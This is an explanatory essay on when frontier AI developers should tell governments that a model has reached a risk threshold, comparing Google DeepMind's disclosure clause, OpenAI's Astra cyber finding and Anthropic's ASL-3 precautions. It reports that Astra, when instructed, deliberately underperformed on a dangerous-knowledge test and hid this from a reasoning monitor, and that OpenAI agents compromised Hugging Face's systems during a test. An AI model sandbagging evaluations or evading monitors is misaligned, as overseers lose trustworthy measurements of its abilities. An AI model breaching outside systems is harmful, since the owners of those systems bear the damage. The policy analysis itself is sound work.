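# When AI developers should tell governments that a model has reached a risk threshold

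## The promise to tell governments about dangerous models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since September 2023, a number of these companies have published safety policies. They describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon, and set out what they will do if one of their models has them. Most of their promises concern their own conduct: they will guard the model against theft, limit what users can get out of it, or hold it back. Some policies also contain a disclosure clause, which covers what the company will disclose, when, and to whom.

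Such clauses matter because a developer tests a new model before anyone outside can use it, so for a time its staff may be the only people who know that the model can do something new and harmful. Officials responsible for public health or cyber defence could use that time to prepare, but only if someone tells them.

The best-known clause of this kind is Google DeepMind's. It is one long sentence and a short list, and the meaning of almost every word in it depends on how a developer gets from a test result to a decision on release.

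### From a test result to a release

In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes a common pattern in which developers evaluate their models for severe risks and then reduce those risks through information security, safeguards on use and internal accountability. Google gives the fullest account of its own procedure in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

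Before any test, Google's staff identify the paths by which a model could foreseeably lead to severe harm, and then the minimum set of abilities a model would need for each path. That minimum is a capability threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Version 3.1 has five. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, help with high-impact cyber attacks, and manipulation that changes people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches one by substantially speeding up AI development, and the other by being able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

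Testers then measure how close a model comes to each CCL, using what Google calls early warning evaluations. These target the harmful scenarios directly, and testers give the model tools and extra computing time because later users will do the same. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. A model that crosses it may not be dangerous yet but could become so before the next full assessment, so crossing it triggers a closer analysis and a response plan. Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable.

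A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Security mitigations protect the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. Deployment mitigations apply when people use the model. The developer trains it to refuse certain requests, monitors what users ask, checks who they are and closes the accounts of those who abuse it.

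Suppose testers ask a new model a hundred questions, each about a step that a novice would have to master to make a nerve agent, and the model answers ninety correctly. That score is a measure of its inherent risk, the risk it would pose with no mitigations in place. The developer then trains the model to refuse such questions and adds a filter that blocks suspicious exchanges. The testers try again, using every trick they know, and get useful answers to two. The remaining risk, called residual risk, includes those two answers and the chance that somebody finds a better trick or steals the weights. The mitigations have lowered the risk but left the model's underlying ability more or less unchanged. The model has still reached the threshold, because Google defines a CCL by the danger a model may pose "absent mitigation measures".

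If a model has reached a CCL, Google staff must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must accept it before release. That body may consider how widely Google plans to offer the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and whether a competitor already offers the same ability with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's model adds little to the danger. For the two thresholds on AI research, the review also covers high-risk uses inside the company. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". A member of the research organisation GovAI, reviewing the policy in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), objected that Google does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal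 teams disagree.

A developer can release a model to some users while withholding it from others. On 30 September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, the first users, a select group of cyber defenders, got the model without its usual guardrails, so Google relied on vetting users to prevent the misuse that refusals would prevent in a public release.

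### How the clause took shape

Google published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024 without a disclosure clause. In a list of future work at the end, the company wrote that it was "exploring internal policies around alerting relevant stakeholder bodies" when, for example, a model met its evaluation thresholds. It did not say which bodies it meant. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, complained that Google had not promised to release test results or even to announce that a model had reached a threshold. He also observed that the document often used the word "aim" but never used "commit". A Google DeepMind employee replied that the company preferred to try out the framework for a while because the science was at an early stage.

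Days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies, including Google, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying this out, except where doing so would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They were still to give trusted actors, including their home governments, the details they could not publish, "as appropriate". Many company policies have since filled in this outline, under which governments receive in confidence information withheld from the public.

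The commitments were voluntary. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with published policies. However, Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the customary safety report. Critics regarded this as a breach of Google's public promises, including those it made at the 2024 summit.

Google's own clause arrived on 4 February 2025, shortly before the summit in France, in version 2.0 of the policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It begins with a condition: the company must itself have assessed that a model has reached a CCL and that the model poses a serious risk to the public. If so, Google aims to inform government authorities. It lists three kinds of information that it may pass on, subject to confidentiality, security and the protection of proprietary material:

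- characteristics of the model that bear on the risk;
- evaluation results, including how the company designed the tests and how robust the findings are;
- mitigation plans, and how far the company expects them to reduce the risk.

Google kept this list unchanged in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025) and in version 3.1 (17 April 2026). The table shows the exact wording side by side.

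| | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "evaluation thresholds are met", as an example | a CCL "that poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety" | as in 2.0 |
| Undertaking | "We are exploring internal policies" | "we aim to share information" | "we aim to share relevant information" |
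| Recipient | "relevant stakeholder bodies" | "appropriate government authorities" | as in 2.0 |
| Purpose | none given | "where it will facilitate the development of safe AI" | "where it will facilitate safety of frontier AI" |
| Possible contents | mitigation plans and outcomes, "in some cases" | model information, evaluation results, mitigation plans | as in 2.0 |

The largest change, between the first two versions, strengthened the promise in some ways but allowed for a later alert. Google went from exploring alerts to aiming to give them, and it named the government as the recipient. But Google had designed the "evaluation thresholds" of 2024 so that a model would cross them while still some way short of a CCL. An alert at that point would have reached outsiders sooner than one under the later clause, which applies only once a model has reached the CCL.

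The edits of September 2025 were small. The word "relevant" gives Google a little more room to select, and the new statement of purpose is arguably a little wider, since "safety of frontier AI" can cover a model already in use as well as the way developers build the next one. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 without mentioning either edit. Google dropped a more important qualification elsewhere in the document. In version 2.0, it warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In version 3.0, it still argued that safeguards work best when the whole industry applies them, but no longer made its own conduct depend on whether others did so.

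The disclosure clause covers less in version 3.1 than in 3.0, although only its spelling changed. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. One of them covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Nearly the same description had defined a CCL in version 2.0 and an illustrative CCL in 3.0. The disclosure clause refers only to CCLs. A model that showed this ability in 2025 could therefore, on the face of the text, have triggered the clause, but a model that shows it today cannot do so on that ground alone. Google may still choose to tell the government about such a model. A separate sentence in 3.1 allows the company to engage outside actors, "including governments", where appropriate, but it includes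 no trigger for doing so and no stated aim of sharing information.

Version 3.1 is the latest known edition. It is at the top of the version list on Google DeepMind's website, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, confirmed on 23 September 2026 that no newer version had replaced it. In October Google still used the two tiers of thresholds, which structure the risk assessments in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

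At the end of the clause in all three versions, Google says it "may also consider disclosing information to other external organizations" so that they can learn from it and coordinate their own precautions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed version 2.0 in February 2025. He welcomed the intention to inform the government, and understood it to apply to risks that reach the trigger "even if they are then mitigated". He also noted that Google had not committed to telling anyone else and would only consider it.

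His reading is generous, given that the clause contains the word "unmitigated". But his remark raises two questions for any developer. If a model has reached a capability threshold and the company has since brought the risk under control, should the company still tell the government? And how much is a promise to inform the government worth if the company promises to inform nobody else?

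## When a threshold counts as reached

A finding about a model or an event involving one can trigger a developer's duty to notify the government. The choice of trigger largely determines how much warning officials get. Google's clause depends on a capability threshold. A policy or law could instead use the amount of computation that went into training, an alert threshold, an estimate of the risk, or an incident, meaning an event in which a model caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set.

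### Five possible triggers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. It is the earliest trigger, because the developer can calculate it before training starts. Fifty thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. An official who has the records of chips and running time can check the calculation without access to the model. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends it only as an initial filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A compute threshold is likely to cause false alarms, because a very large model may be of no use to a weapon-maker, and to miss some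 dangerous models, because a developer with a more efficient training method may build one that stays below the threshold.

An alert threshold normally comes next. Google may base its alert thresholds on test scores, expert assessments or other evidence. If a model crosses one but its abilities turn out to be far from the CCL, and the risk is still acceptable, Google may move the threshold. The framework gives no figures for these thresholds, so an outsider could not tell from a published score whether a model had crossed one.

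OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly uses "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance which suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. On one test of 322 virology questions, the indicative threshold is 31%, roughly what the best fifth of human experts score.

A capability threshold is harder to establish than either of these, but officials learn more from it. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better proxy for risk than compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself, and they would make it the main trigger for safety measures. Outside testers can check such a finding only if the developer gives them enough time with the model, preferably in a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Some findings will be false alarms in the sense that no harm would have followed, for example because nobody who wanted to misuse the capability could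 access the model.

Tests can also miss an ability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A model might even underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes experiments in which testers told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can deceive testers, but not that it is inclined to.

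The fourth possible trigger is the level of risk itself. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries use such thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the ideal basis for decisions in theory, and suggest that crossing one could oblige a company to notify a regulator, but they warn that these thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Estimating AI risk also requires assumptions about who will misuse the model and how well the safeguards will hold, so the estimate usually comes after the capability tests and an outsider can dispute every step. Google's clause combines a capability threshold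 with a judgement about risk.

Incidents produce the fewest false alarms because something has already happened, and when the victim is outside the company, an outsider can often confirm it. The drawback is that the warning may come after the harm. Even so, an incident can set off a warning before other triggers do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of cyber skills. OpenAI had not then rated any of its models at Critical, the highest level in its framework, so an incident trigger would have gone off before one that depended on a Critical finding.

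### Who decides, and how sure they must be

The developer decides whether its model has reached a capability threshold. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or evaluations by outside organisations. It then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI reserves the right to make a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so no test score automatically determines the outcome.

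This arrangement is sensible for research but awkward for disclosure, because the company that wants to release the model also decides when the evidence is complete. If the company must notify the government only after finding that the model has reached the threshold, another month of study delays the notice by a month, even if everyone acts in good faith.

The timing of disclosure therefore depends heavily on the standard of proof. Google's clause applies if the company assesses that a model "has reached" a CCL, so any doubt delays disclosure. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company would disclose even if it were unsure whether the model had reached the threshold. A forecast is a still weaker standard, because it concerns a model's future abilities. OpenAI's framework already uses forecasts for another purpose, requiring extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached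 or are forecasted to reach" Critical capability.

Suppose that on the first of each month during training, a developer tests a model on a hundred tasks. Its experts agree that a model that can solve 60 of them has the dangerous ability. They also know that the number the model can actually solve may be up to ten above or below its score.

| Test date | Score | Plausible range | Standard met for the first time |
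|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 30 | 20 to 40 | none |
| 1 April | 40 | 30 to 50 | "is forecast to reach" |
| 1 May | 50 | 40 to 60 | "cannot rule out" |
| 1 June | 60 | 50 to 70 | none |
| 1 July | 70 | 60 to 80 | "has reached" |

The developer can first see a trend in April, when a continued rise of ten points a month would take the model to 60 in June. In May the top of the plausible range touches 60. The table reads "has reached" strictly, so that even the lowest plausible figure must be 60. A developer that went by its best estimate would report on 1 June. The same scores can therefore lead to disclosure in April, May, June or July, depending on the standard. If the company releases the model in the middle of May, officials get advance notice only from the forecast and the "cannot rule out" finding. If the model never gets past 50, though, both of those reports were false alarms, which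 the strict standard would have avoided.

OpenAI faced this problem with Astra's results in biology. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the level below Critical, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Astra refused many of the questions in four tests related to this threshold. Since it might well have known the answers, OpenAI counted the refusals as correct to get a conservative upper bound. On a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, against an indicative threshold of 80%. Across the four tests, it raised the number of indicative thresholds Astra passed from two to three. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High "precautionarily", and added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It also suspected that two of the tests had become too easy for current models. A test that every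 strong model passes cannot show that any of them is below the threshold, so developers who do not replace such tests will make "cannot rule out" findings more and more often.

### OpenAI's finding on Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

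On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. The preliminary evidence came from expert assessments and from internal tests over the previous few days, which showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion "last night", on 6 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days after the announcement, dates the finding to 7 August. Either way, OpenAI made the finding public within about a day.

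OpenAI addressed the announcement to the public and the "safety and security communities". It committed to testing the model with government agencies but did not mention having told any of them already. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official told reporters the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official did not say when the company gave this notice and described it as being about the delay, so it is unclear whether the administration received the test results or heard before the press did.

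The finding was provisional, but OpenAI acted on it internally. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Its largest planned training run, already on hold after the Hugging Face incident, did not restart until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

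By then the evidence was much stronger, though still mixed. OpenAI's experts had set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found unknown flaws in the core of the operating system, and within 12 hours had used one to gain higher privileges. Astra scored 100% on a public test of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but this was weaker evidence because the model appeared to have memorized some of them from its training data. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on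 a fully hardened target.

A sceptic could cite Irregular's result to argue that Astra had not reached a threshold that refers to "many hardened" systems. OpenAI's own tests on the browser and the operating system are good evidence that it had, but two targets are not obviously "many". This dispute would decide whether any disclosure was due under a "has reached" standard, but would hardly matter under a "cannot rule out" standard.

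Google's clause would not have required OpenAI to report on 7 August, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI had concluded this by 1 September, but it declared the risk sufficiently mitigated the same day, so a company that read "unmitigated" strictly could have decided that it still did not have to report. In the transparency section of its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about its findings for major deployments, but does not promise to notify the government. OpenAI therefore disclosed the finding earlier than either text would have required.

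The announcement of 7 August came 27 days before the release, and the confirmed finding came two days before it. The US government had by then drawn up a voluntary review process that could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Astra had gone through a review. Two days would have left little time for such a review. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tested Astra, had too little time to analyze in depth whether the model could evade monitoring, and did not complete the part of its tests in which the model acts as an agent.

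### Precautions without a finding

A developer can also act on a suspicion that a model has reached a threshold without ever confirming it or ruling it out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of stronger protections against theft of the model's weights and misuse for catastrophic harm. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic had started preparing these protections earlier, when its previous model did not need them but it believed that models due in the near future faced "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold". At the release, Anthropic explained that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, and that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model had not passed the threshold.

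The three standards of proof give different results for Opus 4. A clause based on forecasts would have required disclosure before the model's release, while Anthropic was still preparing. A "cannot rule out" clause would have applied by release at the latest, because Anthropic could not say that the model was below the threshold. A "has reached" clause would not have applied on the evidence of May 2025. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted the company's statement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and wondered whether this meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment. Any promise that depends on a model having reached a threshold has this problem, because a company can take the danger seriously for months without making the finding that would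 bind it.

Google's alert thresholds leave a similar gap. If a Gemini model crosses the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the CCL, the disclosure clause does not apply, even if the company expects the next version to reach the CCL. A clause with the words "is forecast to reach" would probably apply, because an alert is in effect a forecast that the CCL will be reached.

### Reporting before the risk is unacceptable

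These cases support the argument that developers should have to report before they would have to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, makes this argument for a hypothetical project in which the US government develops advanced AI itself. She recommends setting the threshold for reporting a capability below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, with a "significant buffer" between them. Her main reason is that a model can be dangerous before its release, because a thief could steal the weights or the model could escape control during training. Abilities also sometimes appear suddenly, so staff may have little time to act after the first warning sign. She would have technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever training compute has grown by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance.

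The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how long recipients need to prepare. In the example of the hundred tasks, the model gains ten points a month. If officials need two months to prepare before the model reaches 60, developers must report at a score of 40 or lower. If progress doubles to twenty points a month, reporting at 40 leaves officials only one month. Google accepts this reasoning for its internal alerts, and may move them or test more often if models improve too fast for the existing margin.

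The main objection to early reports is that many would be false alarms. Suppose developers test twenty models in a year and two of them reach a capability threshold. An early trigger that catches both but also goes off for six others produces eight reports, six of them false alarms. After several false alarms, officials may be slow to act on the next report. Some false alarms would come from the tests themselves, as with Astra's perfect score on flaws it may have remembered. Koessler and colleagues add that companies tend to set capability thresholds based on whether harm is possible, without considering how likely it is, which can make the thresholds too strict even before anyone adds a buffer.

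How much this matters depends on what a report triggers. If officials only have to read it and ask questions, six false alarms a year would take little of their time, whereas one missed warning could deprive them of all the time they might have had to prepare. The objection is much stronger if every report automatically delays a release. Developers can also reduce confusion by stating which standard of proof they have used, so that nobody mistakes a forecast for a finding. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would need adjusting for private companies, because the technical teams in her project report to their own leadership, and no company has to give commercially valuable results to an outsider.

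There have been too few cases so far to show how often early reports would be wrong. OpenAI confirmed its provisional finding on Astra in less than four weeks, while Anthropic released Opus 4 without having settled whether the model had reached the threshold. Google's framework does not commit the company to publishing alerts it later decides were premature, and without those records nobody outside Google can calculate its false alarm rate.

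## Whether a risk that has been mitigated should still be disclosed

The word "unmitigated" in Google DeepMind's disclosure clause could describe the risk either when the company finds that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) or after it has finished its safeguards. On the first, "discovery" reading, Google would aim to tell the government if it had no adequate mitigation in place on the day of the finding, even if it built one soon afterwards. On the second, "residual" reading, Google would aim to tell the government only about a risk that its mitigations had failed to control.

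Suppose Google finds on 3 March that a new model has reached the CCL for cyber attacks. Its engineers finish the safeguards on 14 April, an internal body accepts them, and the model goes on sale on 1 May. Google should tell officials about the model in March under the discovery reading, but under the residual reading it need not tell them unless the safeguards later fail.

### Which reading fits the text

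The clause lists mitigation plans among the information Google may share with officials. Plans describe unfinished work, so including them makes most sense if Google contacts officials early, before its mitigations are in place. This isn't conclusive, because a company whose first safeguards had failed would also have plans.

The order of Google's procedure supports the same reading. Google decides whether a model has reached a CCL when it assesses inherent risk, before it assesses residual risk, and the disclosure clause starts from that decision. Version 3.1 of the policy defines residual risk assessments in its glossary, but the clause does not use the term. That omission may mean little, because Google kept the clause almost unchanged from version 2.0 and added the glossary only in 3.1.

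Google's wording is more likely loose than deliberate. Read literally, it means that the CCL, not the model, "poses" the risk. A capability level has no safeguards of its own, and Google defines each CCL by the danger that would exist without safeguards, so a literal reader could conclude that every CCL poses an unmitigated risk. That would make the word "unmitigated" redundant.

A better argument for the discovery reading is that the residual reading would make the clause mostly a promise to report failures. Google does not release a model to the public until it judges the residual risk acceptable, so on the residual reading it would have nothing left to disclose about a model that is ready for release. Before release, the clause would apply only in unusual situations. Google might fail to find adequate safeguards and shelve the model, or it might keep using the model internally without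 them, because for misuse risks its policy requires deployment mitigations only before external release. Even then, Google could argue that a model no outsider can use poses no material risk to the public. The clause would apply more clearly if safeguards failed after release, but by then the public would already be exposed.

The residual reading fits ordinary usage, since few people would call a risk "unmitigated" after someone has mitigated it. A company might also think it reasonable to alert the government only to dangers it cannot handle itself.

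Even the discovery reading might produce few disclosures. When it announced version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it continues to apply mitigations before models reach specific critical capability levels (CCLs), as part of its normal development work. If those safeguards are already adequate on the day the company finds that a model has reached a CCL, the risk counts as mitigated on either reading, so companies that prepare better would disclose less.

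On balance, the discovery reading fits the document better, but Google interprets its own clause and could adopt the other reading. Anthropic's former notice clause avoided this problem because it applied regardless of mitigations. Whether a clause should cover mitigated risks depends on what officials could do with a report about a risk that the developer believes it has controlled.

### Why officials might need to know anyway

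A developer can be wrong about its own safeguards, and the staff who approve them work for a company that cannot sell the model without their approval. Even careful testing shows only that the attacks the testers tried did not work. Officials may think of other attacks, and they may know things about terrorist groups or foreign intelligence services that no company knows. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report dangerous capabilities and mitigations together, including cases in which internal safety procedures did not work or the company did not adopt them. It suggests that after a report on new cyber or biological capabilities, national security experts in government could propose further evaluations. Several of the paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind when they wrote it.

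Officials can catch errors in a developer's assessment of a safeguard even if they are worse judges of it than the developer, as long as the two make different mistakes. Kolt and colleagues accept that the recipients of reports may lack the capacity to analyse them. Officials who see only the developer's summary will probably repeat the developer's mistakes, so a useful report has to include the design of the tests and the results.

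Safeguards that work at release may also stop working later. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer on safety commitments explained that users could "jailbreak" models, using certain patterns of dialogue to make them break their own rules, and gave no date by which developers could be expected to solve this. Google's policy provides for changes to safety cases if monitoring after release turns up new information, and Google can include in its assessments the chance that somebody will circumvent or disable the mitigations.

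Developers also withdraw mitigations deliberately. Google mitigated the risk from Gemini 4 Argon by limiting it to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, but it was withholding the model from the public only "for now", according to an AFP report published by eNCA. Anyone who had assessed the risk based on that restricted release would have had to reassess it once more people could use the model.

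Disclosing a mitigated risk before the safeguards fail would let officials know in advance what a jailbreak could expose. Waiting to report until a failure happens would work if safeguards weakened slowly. But a working jailbreak can spread online quickly, and an agency that had never heard of the model's abilities would first have to find out what had been exposed.

Stealing a model's weights removes most safeguards at once. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that a thief can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The thief also escapes monitoring, identity checks and account bans, which apply only to people who use the developer's own service. Google therefore recommends a level of security for each CCL, based on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. For all three misuse CCLs, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which includes extra measures against insiders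 and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyber attacks, but argues that the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation.

That may be a reasonable trade-off, but it leaves a gap that Google knows about and officials might be able to narrow. Google also assesses residual risk when it evaluates deployment mitigations, and judges security separately. It may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if, for example, rival developers protect similar models no better. A finding that the residual risk is acceptable is therefore mainly about the risk from users, and less about the risk from anyone who steals the model.

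Developers can report only the thefts they notice, so reporting thefts is not a full substitute for disclosing mitigated risks. A more serious objection to disclosure is that spies could use a government file on dangerous models to choose which company to attack. This is a good reason to restrict who can read the file, though a capable intelligence service would probably suspect the leading developers of having such models anyway.

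One company's mitigations also don't make another company's model safer. If a developer tells officials that its model can help a novice make a chemical weapon, the officials learn that current methods can produce this ability. A rival's next model may have the same ability with weaker safeguards, or the rival may publish the weights, which would let anyone remove the safeguards.

Google makes this worse by letting a competitor's weaker safeguards count in its own model's favour. Suppose three developers release equally capable models one after another, each with slightly weaker safeguards than the last. The second and third developers can each say that they added little risk, but the total risk has still grown. Under a clause limited to unmitigated risks, perhaps none of the three would tell the government.

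The first finding gives officials the earliest warning, although one company's result does not prove that its rivals are close behind. Those rivals could report their own findings, but a rival may be in another country or may not have promised to report anything. This argument supports disclosing the capability much more than the details of the safeguards, from which officials can learn little about anyone else's model.

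Finally, preparation takes time. Software companies have to repair flaws, and health agencies have to buy tests and medicines. Google relies on such preparation in its own policy. It does not recommend higher security for the cyber CCL, partly because of the potential for "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" after a theft. For the manipulation CCL, it refers to the viability of social defences. People can adapt only to a danger they know about, so a company that relies on adaptation has a reason to tell those who would have to organise it. Google notes that defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are difficult to build, so officials would need even more notice of those.

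If the mitigations hold, some of this preparation will go to waste. How much that matters depends on what officials do. Repairing old flaws in hospital software is worth doing even if no one misuses the model, but stockpiling a treatment for one particular agent is expensive, and a report of a well-controlled risk would rarely justify it on its own.

### An illustrative calculation

The possibility that a safeguard does not work can matter more than the risk the developer expects to remain. The figures here are invented to illustrate this. Suppose that a model with no safeguards would create a 2% chance of severe harm each year. The developer believes that its mitigation cuts this to 0.1%. But there is also a 10% chance that the mitigation does nothing, perhaps because the testers overlooked an entire type of attack. The expected yearly chance of harm is then:

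(90% × 0.1%) + (10% × 2%) = 0.09% + 0.20% = 0.29%

This is almost three times the developer's figure, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the mitigation does nothing.

| Situation | Expected chance of harm per year |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 2% |
| Mitigation certain to work as the developer believes | 0.1% |
| 10% chance that it does nothing | 0.29% |
| Same 10% chance, but the mitigation is perfect when it works | 0.2% |
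| Chance that it does nothing halved to 5% | 0.195% |

The last two rows compare two ways to lower the risk further. Engineers could improve the safeguard until it removes the risk entirely whenever it works, or someone could halve the chance that it does not work at all. The second lowers the risk slightly more. Outside review is one way to do that, so a developer may gain more from showing its evidence to a critic than from another round of improvements.

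Experience is a poor substitute for review, because a year without harm is likely whether or not the mitigation works. A developer that initially sees a 10% chance that its mitigation doesn't work should still put that chance at 9.8% after one year without harm, and at 8.4% after ten.

The result also affects the decision on release. If the company will accept a yearly chance of at most 0.2%, its own estimate of 0.1% is well within the limit, but the expected figure of 0.29% is above it. To stay within the limit, the company would have to be about 95% sure that the mitigation works. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its threat modelling on weapons as a search for scenarios with "additional expected harm at a severe scale". An estimate of expected harm ought to include the chance that the safeguards are useless.

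This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the chance of complete failure is 10%. If it were 1%, the expected figure would be about 0.12%, and the developer's estimate would be nearly right. The second is that the recipients of a disclosure will find the flaw or learn enough to limit the damage. If they do neither, the figure stays at 0.29%.

### What disclosure would cost

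If developers had to disclose risks regardless of mitigations, officials could soon have too many reports to read. Once one generation of models has reached the CCL for cyber attacks, most later models will probably reach it too, so most major releases would require a report. In most of these reports, developers would state that the new model has roughly the same capabilities as the last one and similar safeguards. The reports would be correct, but officials would learn little from them.

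A narrower rule would avoid most of the repetition. A developer could report the first time one of its models reaches a threshold, and again if the ability grows substantially or a safeguard changes significantly. Google already makes a similar judgement when it decides whether a new version of a model needs another full assessment. The rest could go in the routine reports that some laws require.

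Leaks are a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious actors could intercept disclosed information or that its intended recipients could misuse it. Disclosing an unmitigated risk at least offers the chance that somebody will help find a solution, but when a solution already exists, a leak could make it ineffective. For example, a description of which jailbreaks nearly worked would help anyone trying to get past the safeguards.

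Kolt and colleagues suggest giving different recipients different information. A developer might tell only some government bodies about a dangerous capability, and a report on a safety incident could describe the hazardous use without the model's design or training methods. The same approach could work for safeguards, with a first notice that describes the dangerous capability, the type of safeguard and the test results but leaves out successful attacks. Omitting such details would make it harder for officials to find the developer's mistakes. Officials could examine the most sensitive material on the developer's computers instead of keeping copies, though this would take more staff time on both sides.

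Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose. Kolt and colleagues list the loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation and greater exposure to lawsuits. They add that a developer may not want to disclose unless its competitors do too, and that a duty to disclose might discourage rigorous testing. A company that has already mitigated a risk can reasonably ask why it should still accept these harms.

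How much disclosure would harm a developer depends partly on what it publishes anyway. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon included assessments of the model against its CCLs and a chapter on how well its misuse safeguards resist jailbreaks. A confidential notice some weeks earlier would reveal many of the same things to far fewer people. The main commercial risk would be competitors learning early that a powerful model exists. Kolt and colleagues propose "safe harbors", legal rules that would protect companies from liability arising from their reports.

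The remaining objection is that the government can do little with the information. If the developer has mitigated the risk, officials have no reason to stop the release, and they cannot improve the model themselves. Google's clause allows for this argument, since the company aims to share information only "where it will facilitate safety of frontier AI". It could decide that reporting a risk it had already mitigated would not make frontier AI safer.

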